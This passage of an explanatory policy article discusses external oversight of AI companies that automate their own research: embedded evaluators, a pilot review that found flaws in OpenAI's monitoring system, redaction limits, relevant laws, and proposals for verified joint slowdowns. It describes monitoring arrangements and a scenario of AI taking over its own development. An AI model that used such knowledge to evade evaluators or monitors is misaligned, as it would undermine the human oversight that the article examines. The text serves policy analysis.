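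METR argues for assessing a whole company periodically rather than a single model when it is released. This approach suits automated research better, because a company might use an internal model for six months, hand it several steps of AI development, and replace it without a release that would trigger a review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Boston 25 News describes Anthropic's evaluators as monitoring the company's safety efforts from within. This description leaves open which systems they may inspect and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

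Two projects show how much these terms matter, though both began before the commitments. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and provided devices that could not leave the premises.

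The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The repairs were also unverified. The review helped OpenAI, but these limits left the public with little basis for judging whether the improved system was safe.

METR had better terms at Anthropic between August and October. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR used these terms to publish a table describing important evidence that it could or could not discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what caused the acceleration would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a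 training method secret from the public, but a weaker one for keeping the evidence from a second qualified evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules.

McCandlish also said that the METR study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. The study shows that Anthropic can give outsiders extensive access, but it does not fulfil that commitment. An evaluator with a continuing role could return after a new handover and check whether Anthropic had followed earlier recommendations, which a study with a fixed end date cannot do.

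Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR could still be reluctant to publish unwelcome conclusions for fear of losing that access. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that this risk has not silenced it.

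There may also be too few evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers. Companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. Evaluators could agree not to work for a competitor for a period, but this would make the jobs even harder to fill.

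METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations into the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need access to run the models involved and analyse the training data, because a transcript can show what an agent did without showing which part of its training encouraged it.

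### What the law requires

Most AI regulation concerns products, but developers hand over development steps to AI within their own companies. The table covers only whether each set of rules applies to this internal use of AI and who checks compliance.

| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries, and the attorney general can seek penalties. The law requires no independent audit |
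| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, through duties that closely follow California's, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Partly. The duties apply to models on the EU market, and purely internal use is generally exempt unless it is essential to a product or service for others | The EU's AI Office. The voluntary code also provides for independent evaluators in many cases |
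| White House accord, September 2026 | Possibly, through promises about companies' internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of each company's board |

California's rule comes closest to addressing the problem because it explicitly covers internal use, but it concerns catastrophic risk rather than automation itself. A company that handed most of its research to AI and judged the risk to be low would have to report the risk assessment, but not necessarily the share of work done by AI or the success rate of its agents. The state would then depend on the company's judgement, and Anthropic's August report shows that a summary can leave out a lot.

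European law is similarly unclear. An internal model that writes the training code for a commercial model is arguably essential to a product, in which case the exemption would not apply. A company could reply that the internal model is only a research tool. The AI Office could settle the question by stating when a model used to build other models counts as being on the market.

The Associated Press described the White House accord as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still be useful if a company gave it the same access METR had at Anthropic and let it report serious disagreements to the government.

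### The case for slowing down together

Reporting and evaluation can reveal that AI research is becoming too fast to supervise, but they do not slow it down. In a June essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of a joint slowdown that each participant could verify. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures from the essay. Progress could flatten, which Anthropic considers unlikely. AI could make companies far more productive while people still set the direction. Or AI could fully take over its own development, with computing power as the only limit on the pace.

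The third future provides the strongest reason for a slowdown. Anthropic is least certain whether people could solve the alignment problem in that case, since rare faults in one model could accumulate in its successors. A slowdown would also give safety tests, laws and public institutions some of the time they need, which faster research does not provide. Participants would have to slow down together, so that the least careful companies did not set the pace, and be able to check that nobody was cheating.

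In September, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

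Verification is the hardest practical problem. Large training runs need a lot of hardware, which inspectors may be able to count, but better algorithms are much easier to hide. If every company kept a promise to halve its training compute, but AI research made training twice as efficient within a year, effective compute would return to its old level. An agreement would therefore have to cover the research that produces such gains, which is the work companies are least willing to show outsiders.

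Inspections would also have to be frequent. If a forbidden project lasted three months and each monthly inspection had an independent 50% chance of finding it, one project in eight would go undetected. If the company used the same trick to defeat every inspection, that chance could be much higher. Embedded evaluators would help because they could follow research between inspections, but every important developer, including those in other countries, would have to admit them.

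Chan and colleagues point out that automated research could bring forward AI's benefits, as well as better defences and oversight tools. A general limit on automated research would delay these along with the dangerous capabilities. Whether the limit would do more good than harm depends on whether safety research would speed up as much as other research. Safety is often harder to measure, which makes it harder for agents to improve.

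Critics can also point out that Anthropic was accelerating while it asked the industry to slow down. This casts doubt on how much the company would slow down without an agreement, but it does not refute the case for one, because a company that believed it could not safely slow down alone would behave the same way. The credibility of its proposal depends more on whether it accepts inspections and limits that also cover its own research.

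IFP, an American think tank, proposes a narrower alternative it calls "pacing". Governments would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI capabilities, or into research on model safety and society's resilience. Work below the threshold could continue at full speed.

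This would be less disruptive than a general slowdown if the dangerous activities could be separated from the rest. In the Astra case, OpenAI's researchers moved most of the affected computing to other models within a week, which suggests that companies would need to be watched closely. A rule aimed at one activity would have to stop a company from doing the same research under another name, and the evaluator checking compliance would need access to internal projects before any of them produced a model for release.
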